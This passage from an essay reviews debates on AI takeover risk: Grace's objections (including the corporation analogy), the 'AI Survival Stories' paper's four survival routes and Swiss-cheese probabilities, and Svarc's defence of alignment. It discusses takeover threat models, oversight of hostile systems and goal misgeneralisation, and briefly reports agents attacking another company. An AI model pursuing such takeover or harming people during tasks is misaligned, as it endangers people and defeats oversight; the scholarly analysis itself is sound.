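Whether Grace is right depends on how people's values combine. In the ten-unit example, neglecting one value could destroy a moderate amount of what people care about or all of it, so the size of a difference in values doesn't determine how much harm it would do. The comparison with strangers has a similar weakness, since people tolerate each other's values partly because no stranger has ever had the power to rearrange the whole world. Grace could reply that if absolute power would make an ordinary person's values catastrophic, the problem is much more general than AI.

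She also doubts that most goals would give a machine a reason to take over. Controlling the universe might help her find good romance, for example, but gaining control would be so difficult and take so many resources that she has never seriously considered it as a first step. This is close to Gallow's objection to instrumental convergence, but she emphasizes how much taking control would require.

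Her point is convincing for machines that have modest goals and would probably fail at a takeover. It becomes weaker as takeover gets easier, which happens very quickly in Christiano's sudden route because of AI research. A system would also need large or long-lasting goals to have a reason to take over. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* accordingly begins its case by claiming that people will probably build advanced systems with long-term goals. Companies do want agents that can run a project for months, but a system can work on a long project without caring what happens after it ends.

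Grace's most interesting objection is that the argument leads to a false conclusion when applied to corporations. A large company can do things that no individual could, and it pursues goals that aren't quite what humanity wants. By the same reasoning, companies should already have destroyed everything people value, but they haven't, though they do a good deal of harm.

A defender of the sudden route can answer that companies consist of people, think at human speed and can't copy their best employees. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests a more worrying answer. If companies have been tolerable because they need workers and customers, Grace's example is reassuring only while that need lasts, and AI would end it. It's hard to say how much of companies' good behaviour comes from this need and how much from law, competition and the consciences of their staff. Replacing the staff with AI would also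 remove the influence of their consciences, but the law would still apply.

### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examine how humanity could avoid being destroyed by AI. They start from an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each of their four "survival stories" would make one premise false. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems are built, their goals might give them no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the ones that aimed to.

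They use "destroy" broadly, to include near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to control their own destiny, and they consider the next few thousand years. Both choices make it harder for an outcome to count as survival. For example, a ban that collapsed after 200 years wouldn't be enough.

Cappelen and colleagues compare the four stories to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, which let something through only where all the holes line up. If the stories were independent and each had a 50% chance of coming true, the chance of all four failing would be 6.25%. It would be 0.01% if each had a 90% chance, and 41% if each had a 20% chance. They argue that every story faces serious challenges, so they reject the view of a "strong optimist" who is highly confident in all of them.

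The low figures depend on the stories failing independently. Alignment and oversight probably wouldn't fail independently, since both would be much easier if people could understand what goes on inside a model. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people can, and that each of these two stories has a 90% chance of working if they can and a 10% chance if they can't. Each story still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that both fail rises from 25% to 41%. With the other two stories unchanged, the chance of destruction rises from 6.25% to just over 10%.

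Oversight may also fail in the slow route, because it depends on detecting systems that aim to destroy humanity, and there may not be any. Machines with mild goals could still leave people without control over their own future. If neither alignment nor oversight offered any protection, only the two stories in which AI never becomes extremely powerful would remain. If each of those had a 50% chance of failing, there would be a 25% chance that both failed.

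In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc defends the story in which the machines' goals give them no reason to destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues argue that developers will build AI workers with long-term goals that favour some people over others, so these systems can be expected to come into conflict with humans. Svarc answers that nation-states already fit this description, and that this alone is not a strong reason to think they will destroy humanity. He says we would want to know how it would happen, for example with which weapons and under what sort of leader. Like Thorstad, he adds that a machine might want some power without being willing to do anything to get it.

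Svarc also thinks the evidence in *AI Survival Stories* is too weak for its conclusion. The paper cites Shah and colleagues' work on goal misgeneralisation as evidence that human feedback won't solve alignment. Their examples include the language model that asked unnecessary questions about a sum, behaviour very different from wanting to destroy anyone. Shah and colleagues warned that they designed many of their examples to show the problem, so the examples are little guide to how common it is. The paper also cites a spreadsheet of alignment failures. Svarc says half of the entries are older than the feedback method they are supposed to discredit, and many involve no reinforcement learning at all.

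Finally, Cappelen and colleagues argue that companies will have commercial reasons to build systems that aren't indifferent to people. Svarc replies that companies have much stronger reasons to build systems that don't want to destroy humanity. Svarc is surely right about what companies want, but they may not get it, since OpenAI built agents that attacked another company despite having every reason not to.

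Svarc's criticisms are mostly fair, but he argues only that Cappelen and colleagues haven't given good enough reasons to lose confidence in alignment, not that alignment is likely to succeed. Christiano's lectures now describe the kind of mechanism Svarc found missing. The experiments and incidents of 2025 and 2026 are also better evidence than a redundant question about a sum, though none of them involved a system with the goal of removing people as obstacles.
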